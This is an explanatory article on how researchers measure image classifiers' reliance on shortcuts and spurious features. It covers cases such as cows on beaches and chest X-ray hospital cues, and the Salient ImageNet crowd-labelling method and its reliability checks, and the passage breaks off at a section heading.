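# Measuring how far image classifiers rely on shortcuts and spurious features

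## What is a shortcut, and why can test accuracy hide it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "otter" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers judge them mainly by accuracy, the share of new test photographs they label correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how the network reached its answers. If most of the otters in a photo collection are swimming, a network can get most of them right by detecting water. A shortcut is a decision rule like this one, which works on the test photographs because some cue usually accompanies the object, and fails when the cue is missing.

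Much of the work on measuring shortcuts uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes of animals, tools, vehicles, foods and other things. Each class has about 1,300 training images, which a network learns from, and 50 validation images, which researchers hold back to test it. They collected both sets in much the same way, so if water surrounds most otters in the training images, it surrounds most otters in the validation images too. A network that has learned "water means otter" will therefore label most of those otters correctly.

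Suppose a test has 100 photographs of otters, 95 in water and five on land. One classifier detects only water and answers "otter" whenever it finds some. It scores 95% on these photographs, but 0% on the otters on land and 50% on a balanced set with as many otters on land as in water. A second classifier detects the animal itself but misses it in five blurred photographs. It also scores 95%, so the original score can't distinguish the two classifiers. If blur is equally common on land and in water, the second classifier will score about 95% on the balanced set too.

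The water detector would also label an empty lake "otter", but the 100 photographs can't reveal this because every one contains an otter. In a test with many classes, it would mislabel ducks and boats too, so a real network is unlikely to rely on water alone. It will combine water with fur and whiskers in some proportion that the score doesn't show. ImageNet's validation set is too small to work out that proportion by hand. It has 50 images per class, so with the proportions above, only two or three would show an otter on land. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) make this criticism of the standard test set in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* and argue for one with many images per suspicious cue.

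In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the location. All three work equally well on new pictures with the same placement. When the researchers moved the objects to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location. Test images that come from the same distribution as the training images are called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". No i.i.d. test can separate a shortcut from the rule the designers had in mind. That requires out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training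 images.

### Cows, camera traps and chest X-rays

The best-known case is the cow on the beach, from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They ran a commercial image tagger on three photographs. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For the two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels were terms like "beach" and "water". The closest label to "cow" was "mammal" in one, and the other had no animal label at all. Later papers often retell this three-picture illustration as a finding about cow classifiers.

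The same paper reports measurements from camera traps, which are cameras in the wild triggered by heat or motion. Each one stays in place, so its background hardly changes. Beery and her colleagues trained a network on photographs from some cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at the same locations and on photographs from new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, with the same animal classes in similar proportions. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut both rates by more than half (to 8.14% and 19.56%) but did not narrow the ratio between them. The scenery around the animal therefore can't be the whole explanation; lighting and camera angle also change from place to place. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model for recognising wildlife across regions, still uses these photographs as one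 of its two test collections.

The more worrying cases come from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. (AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set.

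Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of the scans from those two systems. The metal token that technicians place on the patient differed between sites, which helped the network, but the network didn't need it, though retellings tend to focus on it. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, about 36 of 49 image regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

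To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, the researchers resampled the data to change only how common pneumonia was at each of the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between those last two scores is too wide to be due to chance.

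Several published COVID-19 detectors were close to a worst case, because their developers had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources, even one unrelated to the disease, therefore separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. They also found that swapping the small left/right markers between a positive and a negative scan shifted the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

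DeGrave and colleagues warned that some shortcuts still work at a new hospital, which complicates the otter example. A network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray in either dataset, and if sex correlates with infection in both, the network can exploit it in both. An out-of-distribution test therefore exposes only the shortcuts that stop working under its change of distribution. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, still gives shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models, and adds that more data does not necessarily help.

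### What researchers look at inside a network

In all these cases, somebody had to suspect the cue before testing for it. That is impractical with 1,000 classes, so the ImageNet work looks for suspicious cues inside the network.

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The penultimate (second-to-last) layer outputs a list of numbers, each called a neural feature. In ResNet-50, a standard network design in this literature, the list has 2,048 entries. Researchers treat each feature as a detector for some visual pattern, such as fur, ripples or petals, and take a high value to mean that the pattern is probably in the image.

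The final layer turns this list into one score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the answer. The arithmetic is a weighted sum. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the value of neural feature $j$ on image $x$, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k,$$

where the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constant $b_k$ come out of training. Suppose one neural feature responds to water and its weight for "otter" is positive. Then every pond raises the otter logit, whether or not there is an otter in it. The sum also gives a simple way of finding out which neural features matter for a class: multiply each weight by the feature's typical value and look at the largest products.

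An activation map shows where in an image a neural feature responds. Before the network reduces the feature to one number, it holds a coarse grid of values, one for each region of the image. Researchers stretch this grid over the image to make a heatmap. They can also use the map as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, to alter only the part of the image that contains the pattern the feature responds to.

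Heatmaps from an ordinary network are often hard to interpret, but adversarial training can help. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change an ordinary network's answer. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters the training images in this way, choosing the changes that most increase the error within a fixed limit, and the network has to learn the correct label anyway. The resulting model, called a robust model, is less accurate on normal photographs, but its neural features tend to match patterns that people can name. One can check this by editing an image to increase a neural feature's value. The edit looks like noise with an ordinary network, but with a robust model it adds more of the pattern, such as extra ripples or petals.

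### Core, spurious and harmful features

The vocabulary for this line of work comes from *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A core feature is a visual feature that is always part of what defines the object, such as a bird's head for the class "drake", even if it is outside the frame in a particular photograph. A spurious feature, such as water for "drake" or fingers for "band aid", tends to appear with the object but is not part of it.

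The same visual feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) show a neural feature that responds to flowers. It is core for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly", because butterflies tend to sit on flowers. Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found a neural feature, probably for mountains, that is core for three classes (among them "volcano") and spurious for three others (among them "ski" and "marmot"). So no single list of bad features can work for all of ImageNet. Instead, annotators have to label class-feature pairs, each consisting of one class and one neural feature that helps to predict it. Human annotators have labelled 5,000 of these pairs.

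These definitions depend only on the object and the photographs, so water would be spurious for "otter" even if every classifier ignored it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use stricter terms, though they admit that a proper definition is difficult. Their running example is the bird feeder in photographs of hummingbirds. The feeder is a correlated feature of the class because it often appears with hummingbirds but can also appear without them. It becomes a spurious feature only once the classifier has learned to treat it as a sign of the class. It becomes a harmful spurious feature if it is enough by itself to make the classifier label a picture "hummingbird" when there is no bird. Researchers can test for this with real photographs.

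"Spurious" has two meanings in this literature. What Singla and Feizi call spurious is roughly what Neuhaus and colleagues call correlated. The two meanings are closer in practice, because Singla and Feizi only examined neural features that contributed strongly to a robust model's predictions, so at least one network had learned to use them. The difference between "spurious" and "harmful" is larger. A classifier might raise its otter logit slightly when an image contains water, but still predict "otter" only when the image also contains an animal. For that classifier, water is spurious in both senses but harmless in pictures of empty lakes, because it isn't enough to produce the prediction "otter".

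Neuhaus and colleagues describe two ways in which a feature does harm. In the first, the classifier assigns a class to images that don't belong to it, as with the empty feeder. This may not lower ordinary test accuracy at all, because hummingbird feeders appear only in the hummingbird class in ImageNet's training images, and a test set from the same source will contain few, if any, feeders without hummingbirds. In the second, two classes share a feature. Fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, and the classifier can mistake images of one for the other, favoring whichever class has more training images with a jet. A feature can have these effects even if it is less common than water in the otter example. The feeder was plainly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

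### Is it a mistake to use context?

People also use context to recognise objects. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, and Neuhaus and colleagues accept that humans use context to become more confident in a decision. On this view, a classifier that learns that otters live in water has learned something true, and it is unfair to call that an error.

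Singla, Moayeri and Feizi give an example from ImageNet in which the flame of a burning match may be so bright that it hides the matchstick. The flame is spurious by their definition because a matchstick doesn't have to be lit. But it is also evidence of a matchstick, and sometimes the only evidence left in the image. Their training method therefore pushes a network towards core features whose locations are known, and uses ordinary training where core features are absent or haven't been located.

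According to Geirhos and colleagues, people's answers suffer much less than a network's when the usual surroundings are gone. A person who sees an otter on a lawn will still say "otter". A classifier can sensibly use water to settle a doubtful case, such as when the animal is a dark blur. The worry is that it will let water override a clear view of the animal or substitute for one. Labelling the feature "spurious" doesn't distinguish between these uses, so the only way to tell them apart is to examine the classifier's behaviour.

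A cue can be reliable and still be a shortcut. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere treat the condition this way, the network might generalise well and pass many external tests. It would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet. Whether the tube is a suitable cue depends on the purpose of the system, which the images don't show. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

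They also count some rules that rely on core features as shortcuts. One of their examples is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". Skin texture is part of what an elephant is, so it counts as a core feature. But a rule that uses texture and ignores shape is still a shortcut in their sense, because it does well on the benchmark and fails on images like this one. Measuring only reliance on spurious features will miss it.

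### A formal definition from 2026

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. They group existing definitions by what supposedly makes a shortcut bad: it fails when the distribution changes, its link to the label isn't causal, or tiny adversarial changes can break it. Their own proposal uses pairs of images on which two features conflict.

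They take a task with two classes and features that have exactly two values. A feature is core if any two images share its value exactly when they share a label. To test whether feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to feature $\beta$, they collect two sets of image pairs: $\Omega_\alpha$, whose pairs differ in $\alpha$ and agree in $\beta$, and $\Omega_\beta$, whose pairs agree in $\alpha$ and differ in $\beta$. For each pair, they record 1 if the classifier gives both images the same label and 0 otherwise, then subtract 1 if the true labels are the same. The averages over the two sets are $S_\alpha$ and $S_\beta$. If $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, then $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ for this classifier, and the size of the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

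In the otter example, the task is "otter or no otter", $\alpha$ is the presence of water, and $\beta$ is the presence of the animal. An otter in water and an otter on land differ only in $\alpha$. The water detector gives them different labels although the truth is the same, so the pair scores 0 − 1 = −1. An otter in water and an empty lake differ only in $\beta$. The water detector gives them the same label although the truth differs, so the pair scores 1 − 0 = 1. All other pairs in the two sets score the same way, so the bias is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. A classifier that always detects the animal scores 0 on every pair and has no bias.

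This definition has advantages over the informal ones. It yields a number, applies to a particular classifier, and covers both kinds of error, missing an otter on land and predicting one in an empty lake. However, it sets a very strict standard for a "core" property, which must reproduce the labels perfectly. A bird's head would not qualify for "drake", because other birds have heads too. Li and colleagues have to assume that a qualifying property exists.

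Their definition of a shortcut, by contrast, is very loose. They prove that if a core feature exists, any classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. This is because the classifier's own answer can be treated as a feature, and that feature meets the definition as long as the classifier doesn't give the same answer every time. A network that fails only on blurred photographs would therefore have a shortcut, though nobody would normally describe it that way. The definition is more useful for comparing two already named features, such as water and the animal, than for deciding whether a network takes shortcuts at all.

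Whether a feature counts as core also depends on which images are in the collection. In the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues criticised, every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative one from another. The source of the X-ray therefore reproduces the labels perfectly there and passes the test for a core feature. It fails the test only once someone adds positive and negative X-rays from the same hospital, just as the water detector fails once someone adds a photo of an otter on land.

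## How were 5,000 class-feature pairs in ImageNet labelled from so few images?

According to Singla and Feizi, most early methods for finding a classifier's spurious features required people to list suspected cues and then label them in the images by hand. Testing a suspected cue could also mean collecting new photographs, such as cows on beaches. If the list left out a cue that the network was using, these methods would miss it.

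Marking is also slow. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) covered only about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten classes. Workers marked the whole object and 18 attributes chosen in advance, and the paper's supplement reports an average of 30 to 45 seconds per annotation. At that speed, annotating each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images once would take more than 10,000 hours, and one annotation per image would not be nearly enough to cover every cue in 1,000 classes.

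Singla and Feizi reduced the labelling by asking people about neural features instead of images. If a neural feature responds to water wherever water appears, one judgement about the feature ("this is water, and water isn't part of an otter") can replace hundreds of judgements about separate photographs. A person can make that judgement by looking at only a few images in which the feature responds strongly.

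### Two earlier uses of neural features

Two groups had already used the neural features of robust models as ready-made detectors. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) used them to explain a classifier's mistakes. Its method, Barlow, passes every image through a robust ResNet-50 and records the values of its neural features. The classifier under study can be a different network, because Barlow uses these values only to describe the images.

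For each class, Barlow then calculates the mutual information between each neural feature and the classifier's errors, which measures how much the feature's value helps predict whether the classifier got an image wrong. Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information and fits a small decision tree to them. The tree splits the images by whether a feature's value is above or below a threshold, and the user looks for branches where errors are concentrated.

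For example, a standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 30.85% of the purses in ImageNet's training set. One neural feature seemed to respond to buckles. Among the purses with low values for this feature, the error rate rose to 41.79%, and these images accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses. A buckle is part of a purse, so the classifier depended too heavily on a core feature. In other classes it depended on a spurious feature, such as the collar on a Rhodesian ridgeback. Barlow doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure, so its user has to.

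The bigger problem is that Barlow relies on a classifier's errors, so it can miss a shortcut that works on every image. Singla and Feizi point out that a classifier can get its images right because of a spurious feature. A classifier that detected only water would make no errors on a collection of swimming otters, so the mutual information between water and errors would be zero and Barlow would find nothing wrong. A few otters on land would produce errors for Barlow to analyse.

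Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, started from the network's final layer instead. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each class has a weight for all 2,048 neural features, which is far too many to inspect. Wong and his co-authors' solution was to keep the neural features and fit a new final layer in which most of the weights are exactly zero. They did this by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights:

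$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\beta\|_1\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the list of weights, $\|\beta\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares and $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. The absolute values are what push small weights all the way to zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer weights in use.

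With about 20 to 30 neural features per class, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%. The new layer was also easier for people to understand. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five neural features that the network used for a class, without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs matched best. The workers picked the photograph that the network scored highest for the class 63% of the time with the new layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

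Singla and Feizi had two objections to this approach. The first was that it can't analyse the failures of standard networks, which are more accurate and more widely used than robust ones. Wong and colleagues did fit their new layer to standard networks, but they acknowledged that pictures of a standard network's neural features are often hard to interpret, and they used robust networks for the examples in their main text. Their robust ResNet-50 was only 61.23% accurate with its original layer. The second objection was that workers searching for spurious features had to name what several images had in common with no region highlighted. Photographs of different things can easily share a sky, a lawn and a fence, and the worker can't tell which of these the network detects.

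### Choosing five neural features per class

*Salient ImageNet* also begins with a robust ResNet-50. Its 2,048 neural features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make just over two million class-feature pairs, most of which hardly affect any prediction. Singla and Feizi needed a way to choose the few worth showing to people, and they wanted one that didn't depend on errors.

They took all the training images to which the robust model gave a particular label, whether or not the label was correct, and averaged each neural feature over them. They then multiplied this average by the feature's weight for the class. If $\bar\phi_j(k)$ is the average value of neural feature $j$ over the images that the model labels as class $k$, the importance of the feature for the class is

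$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j(k).$$

Each of these scores is one neural feature's average contribution to the logit of class $k$. A logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant $b_k$, so summing the scores over all 2,048 features and adding $b_k$ gives the class's average logit on those images.

Here is an invented example for "otter" with three neural features, one each for fur, water and grass. Suppose their average values are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and their weights are 0.3, 1.5 and −0.4. The contributions are then

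- fur: 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.60
- water: 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75
- grass: 1.0 × (−0.4) = −0.40.

Water ranks first because its weight is so large, even though its average activation is the lowest. Its score would be the same if the network labelled every otter correctly, so the score can detect a shortcut that Barlow would miss.

Features with a negative contribution to a class will almost never make the top five. In this example, grass counts against "otter", so nobody would be asked about it, even though such a network might well miss an otter on a lawn. The score is also calculated for one class at a time. If water raised the logits of "otter" and "beaver" by the same amount, it could rank first for both without helping the network choose between them.

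Singla and Feizi kept the five highest-scoring neural features for each class. That is a small part of what the network uses, judging by an experiment that Wong and colleagues ran on their own robust ResNet-50 with its ordinary final layer. Accuracy fell from 61.23% to 28.99% when they kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and to 34.65% when they removed those ten and kept the rest. They ranked features by the size of the weight rather than by contribution, so their figures don't apply exactly to Singla and Feizi's features. Still, it would be surprising if the network relied on only five features for a typical class.

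All of these features also come from a single network, so the ranking misses any cue that other classifiers rely on but this one ignores. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters little, because the photographs determine which patterns predict a class, and nearly every network will therefore learn the strongest ones. Measurements are needed to check whether different networks do depend on the same cues.

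### What the crowd workers saw

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each class-feature pair, they saw two panels side by side. One described the class with its names, a dictionary definition, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs. The other showed the neural feature in three ways.

The panel began with the five training images that most activated the feature, among those the robust model assigned to the class. Five images may have several things in common, so the panel also included a heatmap for each, made from the activation map. In Singla and Feizi's example, the images all contain sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps show that the feature responds to the ground.

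A heatmap sometimes covers two things. In another example, the red region includes both a cougar and the wires in front of it. For such cases, the panel had a third row of pictures, called feature attacks. A program makes each one by changing the photograph's pixels in 25 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the neural feature's value. In the cougar photograph, this amplified the wires, leaving little doubt that the feature detects them. The method only works with a robust model, which is a major reason for using one here.

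The workers then judged whether the highlighted region was on the main object, on a separate object, or in the background. In the form's examples, a cat's whiskers are part of the main object, the baby in a bassinet and the branch under a bird are separate objects, and the greenery behind a grasshopper is background. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to explain their answer in writing. Singla and Feizi admitted only workers with a record of at least 1,000 tasks and a 95% approval rate, and they rejected short, generic explanations.

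Five workers judged each pair. A pair counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background", and as core otherwise. Wang and colleagues reproduce the votes on one neural feature for the class "Alpine ibex", a mountain goat. Two workers chose the main object, two chose the background and one chose a separate object. No single answer had a majority, but the two spurious answers together had three votes, so the pair counted as spurious. Two of those three workers wrote that the focus was on a mountain, while one of the other two thought it was on the animal's leg and head.

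In their explanations, the workers mentioned the "highlighted" regions (heatmaps) more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones (feature attacks) only 29 times, partly because they were instructed to turn to the feature attacks only if the heatmaps were unclear. Most labels are therefore probably based on the heatmaps, and the feature attacks played a smaller part than the method's design might suggest.

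In a first trial, Singla and Feizi defined a feature as spurious if removing it would not change what the object is. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible legs is still recognisably a dog. The researchers changed the test to whether the feature is part of the object, which made limbs core. The original wording would probably have produced a much higher share of spurious pairs.

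They also offer a more formal definition, using three random variables: the label $L$, the core features $C$ and the spurious features $S$. On this definition, $S$ tells you nothing more about the label once you know $C$, or

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C).$$

Once you have seen the whole otter, learning that it is in water tells you nothing more about whether it is an otter. Singla and Feizi call this definition incomplete because real photographs may involve other factors, and the crowd study didn't use it. Instead, the workers judged whether the feature was part of the object. A stranger can more easily answer that question in under a minute, but the answer doesn't measure how much information the feature carries.

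Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may not work when several cues occupy the same pixels. For example, a heatmap can show that a neural feature responds to a face, but not whether it responds to the person's gender, race or expression.

### How many pairs were spurious?

The 2021 study covered 232 classes, which gave 232 × 5 = 1,160 pairs. Workers judged 160 of the pairs (14%) to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. Singla and Feizi used two networks to pick the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy, measured both by true label and by predicted label, so classes of middling difficulty were left out.

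In 2022, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi put the other 768 classes through the same procedure. Of the 3,840 new pairs, 468 were spurious, or 12%. The unusual selection of the original classes therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the overall results much. For all 1,000 classes, they report 4,370 core pairs and 630 spurious ones, though the spurious counts from the two rounds add up to 628 and they don't explain the difference. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 classes.

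The figure of 357 ImageNet classes with spurious features is closer to a minimum than a full count, and some of the other 643 may have them too. In the 2021 study, spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at the top of the list, so examining a sixth or seventh feature would probably have added more classes. Neuhaus and colleagues, who extracted features differently, found spurious features in three classes for which earlier work with activation maps had reported none: leaves for "koala", twigs for "indigo bunting" and forest for "mountain bike".

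The 13% of pairs that were spurious doesn't measure how much classifiers rely on spurious features either. It counts every pair equally, however much the neural feature contributes to the logit. It also depends on how the network divides visual content among its neural features. If one network has a single neural feature for water and another has separate ones for ripples, waves and reflections, the second could have three spurious features for "otter" without relying on water any more than the first.

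Five answers for each of 5,000 pairs makes 25,000 answers. Workers received $0.10 per answer and earned about $8 an hour on average, which implies about 45 seconds per answer. At those rates, the labelling would have taken only a little over 300 hours and cost roughly $2,500 in basic pay. RIVAL10's workers needed a similar time per annotation, but their answers covered only ten classes.

### From five images to six million masks

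To find which photographs contained the pattern in each pair, Singla and Feizi sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of the class by how strongly they activated the neural feature. They gave the top 65, which is 5% of the class, the label that the workers had chosen after seeing five images. At this stage, they chose each class's images by ImageNet's own labels instead of the robust model's predictions, so that every image would be an official example of its class.

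The activation map of each image then became its soft mask. The mask marks, for example, a drake's head for a core pair or the water around the bird for a spurious pair. Because nobody drew the outlines by hand, the masks are rough and may cover only part of the pattern or extend past its edges.

This only works if the neural feature responds to the same thing in the 65th image as in the first. The 2022 paper extended the labels further, to the top 260 images, or 20% of each class. In further crowd studies for both papers, workers judged the heatmaps' focus to be consistent for about 95% of the pairs they checked.

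The same photograph can be among the top 65 for several neural features. In the 2021 study, 1,160 pairs with 65 images each make 75,400 masks, but they fall on only 52,521 different images. This is one reason why published figures for the size of the dataset are hard to compare. There are also three very different totals for the number of masks. Wang and colleagues give 325,000, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi give more than a million, and the website for the University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* gives 6,405,835. None of the papers sets them side by side, but simple arithmetic reconciles them:

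| Published total | Calculation | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 325,000 | 5,000 pairs × 65 images | The images that activate each labelled feature most, core or spurious |
| More than 1 million | 4,216 pairs × 260 images = 1,096,160 | Core masks only, for pairs that passed the heatmap check |
| 6,405,835 | 1,281,167 images × 5 masks | Every training image in ImageNet, with a mask for each labelled feature of its class |

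The largest total includes many masks that probably don't mark anything useful. According to the University of Maryland site, each image has five masks, one for each labelled feature of its class. An otter on dry land therefore still gets a water mask. The program that makes the masks rescales each activation map to run from 0 to 1, so even a faint response can appear as a bright spot. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi caution that masks beyond the top 260 may be lower quality and suggest that users set their own cut-off.

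Singla, Moayeri and Feizi call the whole collection Salient ImageNet-1M. They put the top 65 images for every pair into a test set of 226,946 different photographs and left the other 1,054,221 for training. People testing classifiers mostly need the test set, which has far more images per cue than ImageNet's validation set.

These test images all come from ImageNet's training set, so a classifier trained on ImageNet in the usual way will tend to be more accurate on them than on new photographs. They are also the images in which some labelled feature is especially prominent. They are therefore suitable for comparing the effects of altering different parts of an image, but a poor guide to how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use.

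### Reusing the robust network on other datasets

Applying the original method to a different collection of images requires a robust model trained on that collection, and adversarial training takes a lot of computing and data. Wang and colleagues found that one can often skip this step. They took a robust ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, froze everything up to the penultimate layer, and trained only a new final layer on the new images. The frozen part is called the encoder because it turns an image into a list of 2,048 neural features.

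In the earlier formula, the values $\phi_j(x)$ stay the same and only the weights $w_{kj}$ and constants $b_k$ change. Fitting them takes minutes. The remaining steps are the same as before: multiplying each average value by its new weight, taking the largest contributions, and looking at the images. Wang and colleagues also showed the images of each class that activate the neural feature *least*. It's much easier to see what the feature responds to if the top images all have a certain cue and the bottom ones all lack it.

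They began with Waterbirds, a benchmark whose creators deliberately linked water birds to water backgrounds and land birds to land backgrounds. As expected, the method found this cue. Some of the most important neural features responded only to the background, and the images at the bottom of the ranking showed water birds on land. The method also found core features, such as long, curved necks for water birds and brightly coloured feathers for land birds. The encoder had learned these patterns from ImageNet, without training on Waterbirds.

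Researchers often use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to study how a classifier that tells blond hair from brown relies on gender as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues found neural features in this setting that responded to the face instead of the hair. For each of these features, the people in the top images appeared to be of one race and those in the bottom images of another. A classifier might therefore associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on brown-skinned people with blond hair. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had reported this bias in CelebA before.

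A heatmap alone can't identify this kind of cue, because the red region simply covers a face. Comparing the top and bottom images revealed it, but the finding is still an interpretation of a small number of photographs. Confirming that the classifier treats people differently would require comparing its error rates for people with different skin colours, which the discovery procedure doesn't do.

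UTKFace, the third collection, has more than 20,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Unlike the other two, it isn't a benchmark for spurious features, so there were no known ones to look for. Wang and colleagues found at least one spurious feature for every class, including a suit and tie for "male" and the colour pink for "female" in the gender task, and glasses for "Indian" in the race task. But they examined 15 neural features per class, compared with five in ImageNet, so this doesn't show that UTKFace is worse than ImageNet.

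The new final layers reached 95.3% accuracy on hair colour in CelebA, 86.5% on gender in UTKFace and 77.6% on Waterbirds, whose validation images were designed to break the link between bird and background. Accuracy was only 66.7% on race in UTKFace, which has five classes. Because the race classifier is wrong a third of the time, a more accurate one might use different features from those listed for it.

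Freezing the encoder also limits the method to patterns for which the ImageNet network already has a neural feature. That may be enough for birds and faces, since ImageNet contains plenty of birds and people. But chest X-rays look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, so the network may have no separate neural feature for the metal token that helped to identify a hospital in Zech and colleagues' study, and training a new final layer can't create one.

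## How reliable are the labels?

A label like "water is spurious for otter" comes from two steps. Five workers judged a neural feature from five images, and the researchers then applied that verdict to many more images that activate the same feature. The verdict could be wrong, or it could be right for those five images while the feature responds to something else in some of the others. Even if every label were correct, the search could have missed other cues that classifiers use to recognise otters. The published checks deal mostly with the second step, applying the verdict to more images.

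### Does a neural feature respond to the same thing in new images?

Singla and Feizi tested this in 2021 with a second crowd study. For each of the 160 pairs labelled spurious, they took the 65 training images that had inherited the label and showed workers two panels of heatmaps, one for the five images with the highest activations and one for the five with the lowest. Workers said whether the two panels highlighted the same thing or different things, or whether either panel was unclear. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority answered "same" for 152 of the 160 (95%). The study left out the 1,000 core pairs.

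In 2022, Singla and colleagues checked all 5,000 pairs, going as far as the 260th image for each. For each pair, they picked the five images with the lowest activations and ten others at random, then split the 15 heatmaps into three panels, ordered from highest to lowest activation. Workers marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then compared the panels with each other. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,763 (95.26%) passed. The pass rate was 96.48% for core pairs (4,216 of 4,370) but 86.83% for spurious ones (547 of 630).

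The overall figure is so high because seven in eight pairs are core. Spurious pairs, which matter most for measuring shortcuts, were almost four times as likely to fail as core pairs. One likely reason is that too few photographs clearly show the spurious cue. Nearly every photograph of a drake shows its head, but Neuhaus and colleagues found a plainly visible feeder in only about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, or roughly 195 of 1,300. A list of the top 260 would therefore have to include some in which the feeder is partly hidden or missing.

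The pass rate for spurious pairs fell from 95% in 2021 to 87% in 2022, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. The 2022 study added 768 classes, used four times as many images per pair and had a more demanding form. The pass mark is also uncertain. According to the paper's main text, a majority of the five workers was enough, but according to its appendix, at least four had to agree. Wang and colleagues, who describe the same study, also say four. If every pair had the same chance of passing, the 2021 rate of 95.26% would mean that individual workers accepted a pair about 81% of the time with a pass mark of three, or about 93% with a pass mark of four.

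Workers may also have answered "same" because it was the easy answer. Neither paper describes a control, such as mixing heatmaps from two different neural features to see whether workers noticed. But the workers can't all have clicked "same" automatically, because core and spurious pairs passed at different rates.

A bigger limitation is that both studies test whether a feature is consistent, and a consistent feature can still have the wrong label. For example, workers disagreed about whether the neural feature for "Alpine ibex" responded to the mountain or to the animal. If it responds to the animal's leg in all 15 images, workers will correctly answer "same", and the pair will pass with the wrong label, "spurious". In 2022, the workers doing the check would usually not have seen any of the five images behind the original label, because the form included only ten of the top 255 images.

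### How often is a majority of five right?

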